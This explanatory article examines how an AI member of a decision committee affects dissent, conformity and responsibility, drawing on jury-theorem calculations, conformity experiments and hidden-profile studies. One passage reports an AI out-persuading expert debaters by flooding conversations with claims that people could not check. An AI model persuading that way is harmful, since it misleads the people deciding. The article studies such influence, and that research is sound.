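# Responsibility and dissent when an AI sits as a member of a decision committee

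## What it means for an AI to sit on a committee

A committee is a small group to which an organisation gives a decision or recommendation that it does not want to leave to one person. Hospitals use committees to plan cancer treatment, banks use them to approve large loans, and scientific conferences use them to choose papers. A company's board of directors is a committee that oversees its managers. Until recently all committee members were people, but some committees now also hear from an AI system, often a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can read case files, argue and answer in ordinary language. Such a system is an *AI member* if the committee weighs its view as one among several, whether or not the system has a vote.

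Most AI used in boardrooms does not sit as a member. In *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), Joanne McEnteggart, whose company IQ-EQ administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, says that for now AI mostly summarises papers and tidies up minutes. Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers knows of boards that have given an AI a seat and a vote, but calls this "very uncommon". The rare cases still matter because an AI member affects two things that make a committee worthwhile: each member's willingness to disagree and to treat the result as partly their own.

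### Why organisations decide in groups

Groups are slower than individuals, but people use them for complex and uncertain decisions because several experts together know more than one. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) give this reason in *Competent but Rigid*. At a tumour board, for example, cancer specialists from several disciplines meet regularly to recommend treatment for individual patients. None of them could make the plan alone, because the pathologist knows what the tissue is, the radiologist knows how far the tumour has spread, and the surgeon knows whether an operation could remove it.

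A committee also catches individual mistakes when its members' errors are independent, a condition the French mathematician Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century. Suppose five members choose between two options, and each independently picks the right one 70% of the time. The chance that at least three of them are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵, or about 84%. If four members copy the fifth instead, the committee is right 70% of the time, no more often than one member alone.

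Some errors come from self-interest rather than ignorance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, warns its examiners in *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* that loan officers whose pay depends only on how much they lend may let loan quality slip to meet their targets. A committee has people who earn nothing from the loan review it.

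The last reason is legitimacy. Some decisions are hard on the people they affect, such as refusing a loan that would have saved a firm or recommending comfort care rather than an attempt at a cure. People accept such decisions more readily from a group that followed a known procedure than from one official with a free hand, and sharing the decision also makes it easier on the official. Much of this depends on the procedure. On the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, for example, a member with a conflict of interest does not vote on the matter and the minutes record this, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*. But sharing a hard decision also makes it easier for each member to avoid responsibility for it.

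### From papers to minutes

Most committees work in the same order. Someone prepares papers on the case, the members read them, the chair opens a discussion, the committee decides, and a secretary writes minutes that record the decision and, in a well-run committee, the reasons and any disagreement. Some add a step to protect members' independence. In the nominal group technique, which Zheng and colleagues used in an experiment, members form a view in silence, present their views in turn, discuss them, and only then vote. The effect of an AI's opinion depends heavily on when it enters this order. If it is in the papers, every member reads it before forming a view, whereas an opinion that arrives after the decision can only prompt a correction.

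Committees also differ in how they turn views into a result. Under majority rule, three votes out of five are enough, and a member who disagrees can be outvoted, but the dissent still shows in the count. A vote is *pivotal* if changing it would have changed the result, so each of the three winning votes is pivotal in a 3–2 decision, but none is in a 4–1 decision. Under consensus, the committee keeps talking until everyone can at least accept the outcome. One objector can hold up the decision, which gives that member more power than under majority rule but also exposes them to more pressure. In a third arrangement, the chair listens to everyone and then decides alone. The other members can influence the decision only by persuasion, so an AI without a vote has the same formal standing as every human member except the chair.

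### Observer, adviser, voter

An AI member can hold one of three kinds of seat. An *observer* follows the meeting and may comment. In February 2024 the Abu Dhabi conglomerate International Holding Company (IHC) gave such a seat to a system named Aiden Insight, which it described as a non-voting observer on its board (IHC, 2024). An *adviser* gives a recorded opinion on each case. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tumour board at the university hospital in Mainz, Germany, heard the recommendations of two LLMs on 17 patients, each time after reaching its own decision. A *voter* has a vote that counts towards the result. *First in the Region* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025) announced such a member, SKAI, as a "digital independent member" of the Kazakh fund's board.

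An AI's official title is a poor guide to its role on a committee. A year after the Abu Dhabi announcement, IHC (2025) credited its observer with "executing strategic tasks", and by May 2025 a new version was making strategic recommendations, according to Aletihad's *International Holding Company unveils next-gen AI observer* (2025). The observer is therefore acting as an adviser, at least if the board records its recommendations.

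In 2014 the Hong Kong venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that an algorithm called Vital had joined its board, but sources disagree on whether it could vote. Bana and Julka (2026), in *The rise of AI board members*, write that Vital earned voting rights on investments, relying on a newspaper article from 2017. Zheng and colleagues report that it was always an observer, because Hong Kong does not allow non-human entities on boards. *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (2024), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, also lists it as non-voting. The non-voting account is more likely to be right because it explains how the other arose, since the firm had announced a board member that the law did not recognise.

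An AI that only drafts papers or takes minutes is not a member of the committee. Lloyds Banking Group in Britain mainly uses its "board bot" to help executives prepare for meetings, Retail Banker International reports. At United Fidelity Bank in Indiana, an AI transcribes board discussions that can last five hours, which has cut the time needed to produce the minutes from two days to four hours, according to Bank Director. Neither report contains evidence that the tool changed a decision.

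Tools that summarise files and draft minutes probably influence some committee decisions too. A forty-page loan file contains perhaps a dozen facts that could justify refusing the loan, but a two-page summary has room for five, and members rarely discuss a risk they have not read about. If the software records a sharp objection as "members discussed the risks", the objector cannot use the minutes to prove the objection when an auditor later asks why the bank lent the money. Members can argue with an AI member's opinion because it is labelled as one, but they may mistake a summary for the case itself.

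### One loan, five seats

A single invented case will help to keep the mechanisms apart. A family firm that makes office furniture asks a regional bank for €2 million to buy new cutting machines. Banks set limits on what each person may approve, and the OCC notes that the authority to lend can belong to an individual or to a committee. This loan is above any one officer's limit, so it goes to a credit committee with five seats:

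- the chair, who is the bank's chief credit officer;
- the lender, who brought in the customer and has visited the factory;
- the analyst, who built the forecast of the firm's cash flow;
- the risk manager, who watches how much the bank has lent to each industry;
- the trade specialist, who knows the furniture business.

*General credit risk management* (2026), guidance from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, lists points that banks should consider and document. The file covers these points, including the purpose of the loan, the source of repayment, the firm's record and its capacity to repay under various scenarios, the state of its industry, the terms, and the collateral. The committee reviewing the file decides by majority, and the chair breaks ties.

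The loan looks good from the file alone. But the lender heard at the factory that the head of production is about to leave. The analyst knows that one customer buys 40% of the output, the specialist knows that this customer is trying out a cheaper supplier, and the risk manager knows that the bank has already lent to too many furniture makers. The bank could tolerate any one of these facts, but together they are a reason to refuse the loan. Psychologists call this kind of task a *hidden profile*, in which members can identify the best option only if they share facts that each alone holds.

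In the second version of the case, the trade specialist has retired and an AI has the fifth seat. It has processed the whole file, years of trade press and every loan the bank has made to similar firms, and it recommends approval. It has no access to what the lender heard at the factory unless somebody typed it in. If the AI is an observer or an adviser, only four votes count, and a 2–2 split goes to the chair's casting vote. If it is a voter, its vote decides a 2–2 split among the people. McEnteggart told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. An *override* occurs when the human members decide against the AI's recommendation, whatever its role.

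An AI that is more accurate than every person on a committee can still make the committee less accurate if the people defer to it. Suppose, in Condorcet's model, that the AI is right 80% of the time and each of the four people 70%, with independent errors as before. A majority of the five is then right about 86% of the time, slightly better than the all-human committee's 84%. If the four people defer to the AI, the committee is right only 80% of the time. The numbers are invented and real errors are never fully independent, but the direction of the effect does not depend on unusual assumptions.

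### Disagreeing, feeling responsible, answering

*Dissent* means stating or voting a view that differs from the majority's or the chair's. If five friends have agreed on a restaurant, a sixth who says it is too expensive is dissenting. The opposite is *conformity*, which means changing one's stated view towards that of others, either because they may be right or because disagreeing is unpleasant. The sixth friend would be conforming if they thought the restaurant was too expensive but didn't say so.

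*Diffusion of responsibility* is the drop in each person's effort or sense of duty when others share the task. On the credit committee, the analyst might check the forecast less carefully because the risk manager will also look at it.

*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. For example, the treasurer of a sports club explains the accounts to members, who can vote for a new treasurer. *Liability* is legal accountability, the duty to pay or be punished for harm. A driver who dents a parked car must pay the owner for the repair.

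People often confuse these ideas after something has gone wrong. Suppose the committee approves the loan on the AI's advice, then the furniture maker loses its big customer and stops paying. The members who voted for the loan caused the decision, and so did the AI if its recommendation changed somebody's mind. Software can cause a decision in the same way a misprint in the accounts can.

Blame is narrower, because it requires that a person did something wrong and could have done otherwise. The lender who knew about the head of production and kept quiet deserves some blame, but an analyst whose careful forecast turned out wrong does not. Philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when it seems that somebody should be to blame but nobody fairly can be, as can happen if the loss resulted mainly from the AI's recommendation and no member was careless in relying on it.

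Who must answer for the loss depends on the office a person holds, not on either of these. The chair has to explain the loan to the bank's directors even if the committee did everything well and the borrower had forged the accounts. An AI cannot take over that duty. Bana and Julka write that company law in most jurisdictions requires directors to be natural persons, and that directors keep their duties of care and loyalty however much an AI shapes the discussion.

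### What kinds of evidence exist

Few researchers have observed a working committee with an AI member, so most of what is known comes from simpler studies. The studies furthest from a real committee are theoretical. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) extends the reasoning about independent errors to several AI advisers through derivations and simulations, without data from people. Such results hold if their assumptions hold, but it is uncertain whether real members behave as assumed.

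Experiments on individuals measure how people respond to AI, but without a committee around them. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made predictions about matters such as income and reoffending, then saw the opinions of a panel of AIs and could revise their answers. Such experiments can show how far a person moves towards an AI's opinion, but not whether that person would have spoken up in front of a boss or worked less hard because colleagues were there.

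Laboratory groups come closer to a committee with an AI member. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, pairs of teachers ranked essays together with a voting AI. The University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member* describes a comparison of all-human teams with teams whose AI member held either all the relevant information or only part of it. These groups do discuss and decide, but their decisions affect no actual patient or borrower. The technology also becomes outdated quickly. The AI in the teachers' experiment answered from templates that a hidden researcher selected, so its trouble following the conversation is weak evidence about how well an LLM of late 2026 would do.

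Many medical studies measure *concordance*, the share of cases in which the AI recommends what the human committee decided. In *Assessment of decision-making with locally run and web-based large language models*, two LLMs agreed with a tumour board on 84% and 92% of 25 simulated cases. High concordance shows that the AI usually recommends what the committee decides, but not which of them was right when they differed or how members would have behaved with the AI in the meeting.

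Studies inside working committees are the most valuable and the rarest. The Mainz study is one, with real patients and specialists, but the ethics committee required the board to decide before seeing the AI's answers. This sensibly protected the patients, but it means the study cannot measure how an AI's opinion influences an undecided board.

Companies mostly provide announcements. *Mubadala to have an AI member on its investment committee in 2025* (Kamel, 2024) reported one such plan, at an Abu Dhabi investor with $330 billion under management. An announcement is decent evidence that a company intends to give an AI a seat, but it doesn't show whether committee members still argue once the AI has joined.

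## How the AI's opinion moves the other members

Some committee members often follow the AI some of the time, but they rarely defer to it on everything. If they copy it too much, the committee does worse than it would have without the AI. Condorcet's reasoning about independent votes can be used to work out how much copying is too much, at least for an idealised committee.

### What copying costs

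Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 assumes that voters make independent errors and all have the same better-than-even chance of being right, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right increases as an odd-sized group grows, and approaches 100%.

Suppose that each of the five people on the bank's credit committee is right about 75% of loans. By the same calculation as before, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Now an AI that is right 85% of the time takes one of the five seats. When the AI is right, only two of the other four members have to be right for the majority to be right, which happens 94.9% of the time. When the AI is wrong, three of the four have to be right, which happens 73.8% of the time. Overall, the committee is right 0.85 × 94.9% + 0.15 × 73.8% = 91.8% of the time, about two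 points more often than with five people.

That gain assumes that the four people ignore what the AI thinks. If each of them instead copies it in a random half of cases, a person's chance of being right rises to 87.5% when the AI is right and falls to 37.5% when it is wrong. The committee then does worse than it did without the AI:

| How the four people vote | Committee right when the AI is right | Committee right when the AI is wrong | Committee right overall |
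|---|---|---|---|
| Each judges independently | 94.9% | 73.8% | 91.8% |
| Each copies the AI half the time | 99.3% | 15.2% | 86.7% |
| Each always copies the AI | 100% | 0% | 85% |

Copying the AI helps little when it is right, because the committee nearly always got those cases right anyway. Copying does harm in the 15% of cases where the AI is wrong, because the people would usually have outvoted it otherwise. With these numbers, the committee's accuracy falls below the all-human committee's 89.6% once each person copies the AI in a little more than a fifth of cases.

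Adding people would not solve the problem. Once each person copies the AI more than a third of the time, each is more likely to be wrong than right when the AI is wrong. A larger committee is then more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes, and as it grows, its accuracy approaches the AI's own 85%.

Copying is hard to prevent because it makes each member a better judge of loans. A member who follows the AI half the time is right in 80% of cases instead of 75%. But when every member does this, the committee as a whole makes worse decisions.

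### Shared errors and tied votes

The AI can have this effect without a seat on the committee. Suppose the committee goes back to five people, but each of them privately asks the same LLM about the loan the evening before and adopts its answer half the time. Each is now right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right in 94.2% of cases. It is right in only 87.8%, because when the model is wrong about a loan it misleads several members at once, and they might never discover that this is why they agreed.

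A secret ballot would not help here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that votes are not necessarily statistically independent just because the voters do not influence each other. Shared evidence, a shared method or even a hot room can push several people towards the same error. On the furniture loan, all the members and the AI have read the same file. If the borrower forged the accounts, a sixth or seventh reader adds very little.

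A bank that adds an AI to an odd-numbered committee without removing anybody gets an even number of votes, a case that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. With five people at 75% accuracy and an AI at 85%, all independent, the six members split 3–3 in 11.4% of cases. If the chair breaks the tie, the chair's side is right 47% of the time. If the AI breaks it, its side is right 65% of the time, because the AI is the more accurate voter. Giving the AI the casting vote would therefore make the committee more accurate, but the AI would then decide the loans on which the people are most divided. A bank may well have reasons to refuse this, but it should know that refusing means giving up some accuracy.

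### The pressure of agreement

People copy others more in some situations than in others, though all of this treats copying as a fixed habit. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked small groups to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who do this alone almost never make a mistake. Only one person in each of Asch's groups was a real participant. The others were working for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. On those trials, participants went along with the group 37% of the time on average, according to *More Isn't Always Better*.

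Asch then had one of the others give the right answer, and participants made errors about a quarter as often. Errors also fell when the other dissenter gave a different wrong answer, which suggests that much of the pressure had come from being alone. An AI member could be the ally that a doubtful lender needs, or it could join a majority of three, so that the lender faces four members who all agree.

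The 2026 experiment on panels of AI advisers tested whether people respond to agreement among AIs in the same way. Its 348 participants worked alone, each making 50 yes-or-no predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They could revise each answer after seeing the advice of one, three or five AIs. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right in exactly 70% of the test cases, and an LLM was used only to put their reasons into words. Without advice, participants were right 64% of the time.

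Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the tasks. On the income task, for example, those with three advisers averaged 73.7% and those with one averaged 70.6%. Five advisers brought no further gain, and on the reoffending task panel size made no significant difference to accuracy.

Whether the advisers agreed mattered more than how many there were. On the income task, participants whose first answer differed from that of a three-AI panel switched 84% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 44% of the time if it was split 2–1. Participants whose first answer was correct kept it only 21% of the time when the panel was unanimously wrong, compared with 60% when two of the three AIs were wrong.

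A single dissenting AI in a panel of five also weakened the pull of the majority. On the reoffending task, participants who had disagreed with the majority switched to its answer in 67% of cases when all five advisers agreed, but in 38% when one dissented. The rate fell from 65% to 42% on speed dates and from 88% to 74% on income, though the income drop was too small to rule out chance. The effect was in the same direction as that of Asch's ally, but weaker. When the panel split 3–2, its advice no longer improved people's accuracy on any task.

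Some of this switching was sensible. Unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones, so a participant who switched to agree with five unanimous advisers may have been treating their agreement as evidence rather than yielding to pressure. Participants' comments suggest that both happened. One wrote of changing an answer "when thinking in terms of majority voting", while another found that repeated similar opinions "felt pressuring".

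The researchers also gave some of the panels human faces, names and a conversational tone. Participants rated these advisers as more human but did not follow their advice more often or make more accurate judgments with it. If that carries over to committees, calling a system Aiden affects the other directors' votes less than what the system recommends and who agrees with it. However, these participants had no colleagues in the room, and a name may have a different effect when the chair treats the system as a member.

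### Yielding in public and in private

Psychologists call conformity *informational* when people yield because the others may be right, and *normative* when they yield because disagreeing is unpleasant. This matters for a committee because a secret ballot can protect members from disapproval, but they will still remember what they have heard.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared how people and an AI influenced 165 participants facing moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. The researchers work at the neuroscience laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, three groups heard an answer that went against the usual moral view. One group heard it on a video call from six people who were secretly helping the researchers. Another heard it from a robotic voice they believed to be an AI, and for the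 third group the voice added a reason of one or two sentences, such as an appeal to an ethical principle. A control group heard no answer.

The AI had about as much effect as the six-person majority when it gave reasons, but much less when it gave only its answer. The difference between the AI with and without reasons was large, at 0.8 standard deviations. The difference between the AI with reasons and the human majority was small and not statistically significant. However, each group had only about 40 people, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected, and the results don't establish that the two had equal effects.

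Participants also wrote each answer on a private form. Of the answers they gave aloud in front of the human majority, 56% differed from what they wrote down, compared with only 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons. Most of the yielding to people was therefore only public, whereas the researchers infer that the AI's reasons had changed participants' minds. The figures fit that inference, but participants filled in the form straight after speaking, and the experiment did not check their answers again later.

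In interviews, 57 of the participants gave reasons that match this pattern. Those who had faced the human majority talked about anxiety, and one mentioned "fear of judgement". Those who had heard the AI's reasons tended to say it knew the moral rules better than they did, and used it to confirm that they were on the right track, but they still regarded the decisions as their own. Those who had heard only its answers, without reasons, dismissed the AI as badly trained or soulless, and one asked "what is AI going to do to me?"

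If committee members react in the same way, a secret vote would remove much of the chair's influence but hardly any of the AI's. Asking members whether they felt pressured would not reveal the AI's influence, because people persuaded by reasons do not feel pressured. A committee wants its members to be persuaded when the reasons are good, but in this experiment the researchers chose the answers before anyone wrote reasons for them.

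### When members also hear each other

Working with colleagues strengthened the AI's influence on people in the one experiment here that compared groups with individuals directly. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, had 326 online workers predict whether defendants would reoffend. Some worked alone, and others worked in groups that used a chatroom to reach a consensus. All of them saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool that several American states have used.

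The groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. These effects offset each other, so the groups were not significantly more or less accurate than individuals. In the chat logs, the tool shaped the discussion in two ways: people took its prediction as the starting point for their own, and they let it break the tie when they disagreed. Breaking ties is a social use of the AI that a person working alone doesn't need, because it ends an argument without anyone having to give in to a colleague.

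Encouragingly, discussion made groups more confident than individuals when they did overturn a wrong prediction. Chiang and colleagues also found that groups whose members had more varied styles of thinking relied on the AI less but were not more accurate. Relying less on an AI helps only if members can tell which of its recommendations to reject.

In Zheng and colleagues' essay committees, the AI spoke and voted, unlike COMPAS in that experiment. Ten pairs of English teachers in China each joined a video call with an AI called AESER and ranked three stories about patience by American schoolchildren. They followed the nominal group technique, with 15 minutes for silent assessment and 15 for discussion, and two votes out of three decided each place in the ranking.

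AESER's opinions came from a real neural network trained on essays that people had graded. Its scores on new essays agreed closely with the human grades (0.815 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). It explained its ranking by quoting the sentences that had raised or lowered a score most. After about five seconds of silence, it would ask a teacher about a point where they disagreed. If it was unsure about two essays and the teachers disagreed with it, it could offer to swap their places in the ranking.

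Nine of the ten groups ended with the ranking AESER had proposed at the start. In the tenth, the two teachers suggested a different order, AESER accepted it, and the vote was unanimous. Of the 11 teachers whose first ranking differed from AESER's, seven adopted AESER's ranking.

The teachers' opening positions explain a good part of this apparent near-total deference. In seven groups, one teacher already agreed with AESER before the discussion, so its ranking had two of the three votes. In another, both teachers agreed with it. AESER's ranking won in only one group where both teachers had started with a different ranking. Its vote had a large effect even where it persuaded nobody, because a third vote decides the outcome when two people disagree.

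In five of the seven split groups, the outvoted teacher adopted the majority's ranking in full, and in the other two the outvoted teacher moved closer to it. Several of these teachers credited their human colleague's arguments and said that AESER had not persuaded them. One, however, reported still disagreeing after the colleague had spoken and beginning to doubt only after seeing that AESER's ranking was exactly the same as the colleague's. The outvoted teachers also tended to rate AESER as more powerful than their partners did, at 3.6 against 2.4 on a seven-point scale.

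AESER had introduced itself as trained on about a thousand essays, and half of the teachers said that this made it more credible. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the data may have felt like a crowd of hidden examiners. This is speculative, but it would explain why one machine and one colleague could exert the sort of pressure that Asch produced with a whole group.

The study had no all-human groups, so it is unclear whether a third teacher would have influenced the pairs as much as the AI did. There was also no correct ranking, so the teachers who changed their minds may have made the result better or worse. The two teachers in most pairs had similar experience, unlike the members of a committee with a powerful chair.

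The simulation also limits the study. A hidden researcher picked AESER's answers from templates, which avoided the mishearings of the speech software of the time but left AESER unable to join in a real argument. When two teachers disagreed about whether an essay was off topic and one asked AESER for help, it could only list sentences from the essay. Many teachers complained that it repeated itself, and one said it had "no presence". The study is therefore decent evidence of how an AI's ranking, reputation and vote can influence two people. Since AESER made hardly any arguments, the study offers little evidence of how an AI's arguments can influence them.

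### When the AI can argue

Current models can follow a discussion, answer the question about the off-topic essay and give a new reason when the first one fails. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive this makes them in four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

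The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the policies themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points on average, and the AI moved people by 4.6 points more. After a further eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, 43 of them returned and still lost to the AI.

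The advantage extended from opinions to actions. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity after the conversation. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote messages of about 294 words in less than a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The people they were trying to persuade were very poor at noticing which persuaders were making things up.

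This suggests that the form of the AI's contribution matters a great deal in a committee. An AI that speaks in turn, for two minutes like everyone else, may be about as persuasive as a very good debater. An AI that answers each objection with a page of text, which nobody has time to check before the vote, has the advantage that let AI beat the debaters. The lender's single remark about the head of production would have to compete with all that text.

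Committee members differ from these participants, who were paid volunteers talking to a stranger about politics. Specialists know their cases, and knowledge protected participants somewhat. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people they contacted again five to ten months later. But a credit committee votes the same afternoon, so the effect would have to fade much faster to reduce its influence on the vote.

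### Combining judgements that people made separately

Hearing an AI's opinion can still be useful. A doctor who decides alone usually gains from good advice, and there are no other committee members whose independence it could weaken. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians corrected 35% to 47% of their initially wrong diagnoses after AI advice, depending on the physician. Occasionally they also gave up a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

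The order of opinions may matter less for a single person than one might expect. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, who were right 85% of the time when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it followed their own assessment. The difference was not significant, and both groups beat clinicians using traditional resources, who reached 75%. But the AI alone scored 90%, so following it was rarely a mistake. The trial also could not measure what happens when the same AI influences five people who are supposed to check each other. That shared influence is the main argument for letting the AI speak last on a committee.

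The best evidence for keeping judgements separate is *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025). The study used more than 2,100 vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients, and over 40,000 diagnoses by physicians and AI models, according to the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. The researchers combined the diagnoses by calculation, without any discussion between the physicians and models. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only AI models. Adding even one AI to a group of physicians helped, as did adding physicians to a group of models.

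Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to physicians and models making different kinds of errors. This is Condorcet's independence in practice, and members lose it when they adjust their opinions to the AI's before recording them. A less accurate human can therefore still be useful beside a more accurate machine, because the human only has to be right in some of the cases where the machine is wrong.

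These groups were simulated and worked from written cases. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* notes that the advantage holds particularly for open-ended questions with many possible answers, and less for simple yes-or-no decisions. A plausible reason is that when a patient could have any of fifty diseases, people who are wrong will usually name different ones, so the right answer stands out even if only a few people name it. In a vote on whether to approve a loan, everyone who is wrong votes the same way.

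## How an AI can add to dissent or take its place

Separate judgements keep committee members from copying each other's mistakes, but they don't combine the facts that different members hold. If each member knows only part of the case and every part supports the wrong answer, counting independent votes will give that answer. The members have to discuss what they know, and they usually do so more thoroughly when one of them disagrees.

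### Four facts and a vote

The furniture loan is an example. Suppose the file contains three good reasons to lend: the firm has always repaid on time, its premises are worth more than the loan, and its forecast profits cover the instalments. The lender, the analyst, the risk manager and the trade specialist each also know a different fact that counts against the loan, while the chair knows only the file. For simplicity, assume all seven points carry equal weight.

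Each of the four members counts three points for the loan and one against, so a vote at the start of the meeting goes 5–0 for approval. Together, the seven points are three for and four against, so the committee should refuse. Sharing one or two of the private facts would not change the result, and sharing three would only tie the count at three each. If each member has an even chance of mentioning their fact, all four facts come out in one meeting out of sixteen. If each mentions it 80% of the time, all four come out in 41% of meetings. Members could therefore share far more than before, and the committee could still approve most loans like this one.

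Real groups do badly at such tasks, and *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) explains why. Members often compare preferences and settle on the popular option before going through the facts. When they do discuss facts, they spend more time on those that everybody has, because more people can bring them up. They also favour facts that support what they already prefer, so a lender who wants the loan approved has little reason to mention the head of production. In the first hidden-profile experiment, published by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were spread among them.

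### Why a mistaken dissenter helps

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement helps groups solve a hidden profile, even when nobody starts out with the right answer. Groups of three students had to choose one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But in most groups each member saw only six points per candidate, so the best one looked worse (three good, three bad) than the others (four good, two bad). Each student first chose a favourite alone. The experimenters then formed some groups whose members agreed and others whose members disagreed.

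| What the members favoured before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Different candidates, all wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Different candidates, one of them the best | 42 | 62% |
| (Comparison: every member had all the facts) | 19 | 100% |

Groups that disagreed discussed the pilot candidates for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 minutes for groups that agreed. They mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%, and came back to each fact about twice as often. These differences held whether or not anyone favoured the best candidate. One of the groups that agreed chose its pilot without mentioning any facts.

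There is strong evidence that a dissenter helps a group when the dissenter is right, but weaker evidence that a dissenter who is wrong also helps. The weaker evidence is that 12 of 46 groups succeeded when their members favoured different wrong candidates, compared with 2 of 28 groups without dissent. That difference is only just statistically significant, and about three-quarters of the groups with dissent still failed. Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit in 1985.

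Still, a mistaken objection could plausibly bring out useful facts. Suppose the trade specialist opposes the furniture loan, wrongly believing that the new machines are overpriced. To show that the firm can afford them, the analyst goes back through the sales figures and mentions that one customer buys 40% of the output. This reminds the specialist that the same customer is trying out a cheaper supplier. Once the specialist mentions this, the committee has heard two of the four missing facts.

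A dissenter also makes it easier for others to speak up, as the ally did in Asch's experiments. In Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth says that a challenge to the majority "actually liberates people", even if the challenger is wrong.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

A committee whose members agree too easily can appoint a *devil's advocate*, a member who argues against the favoured option whatever they believe. Nemeth has tested whether this works as well as sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the design of one experiment, in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each learned on the first ballot that two others shared their preference for a low sum. In some groups, a fourth person, B, argued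 for a high one. The experimenters wrote all the arguments in advance, so B's were the same in every group. But some participants believed B meant them, while others knew the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. Their new experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, and compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to believe the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one who had kept their own opinion private. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, so being known to believe the argument did not make up for having been assigned the role.

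The advocate's behaviour may be part of the problem outside the laboratory, where nobody scripts the arguments. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, points out that advocates gain little by arguing hard for an unpopular position, and often don't argue hard for it. It recommends giving roles to experts who know different things, so that the disagreement is real.

Still, a committee with no dissenter may well do better with an assigned one than with nobody. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews which found that techniques such as devil's advocacy improve group decisions, though they add that the benefit could come from the structure these techniques impose on a discussion.

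### An AI that argues against the majority

An LLM seems well suited to the role of dissenter because it has no promotion to lose and can object at every meeting without making enemies. Chiang and colleagues, who had earlier seen chatroom groups rely heavily on COMPAS, built an LLM-powered devil's advocate for groups in 2024. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in groups where one member had less power than the rest.

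They recruited 96 people in South Korea and divided them at random into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups had 20 minutes in a text chat to choose, for example, which employee to promote to team leader. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe choice and juniors a bold one, so the junior usually faced a majority of three. The seniors would also decide together whether the junior got a bonus, which gave the junior a reason to keep quiet. (In the end everybody received the same pay.)

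Each group did one task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, an LLM followed the discussion, identified the majority view, and posted a counterargument after every eight messages. It acknowledged the majority's view before gently raising its objection, usually as a question.

Juniors were more satisfied with the process and the outcome, and felt less marginalised, with the AI than without it. One said the AI's persistent arguing made the atmosphere "more fluid". But juniors did not feel safer disagreeing, and the seniors still usually got what they wanted, with about 80% of decisions across the whole experiment matching their preference.

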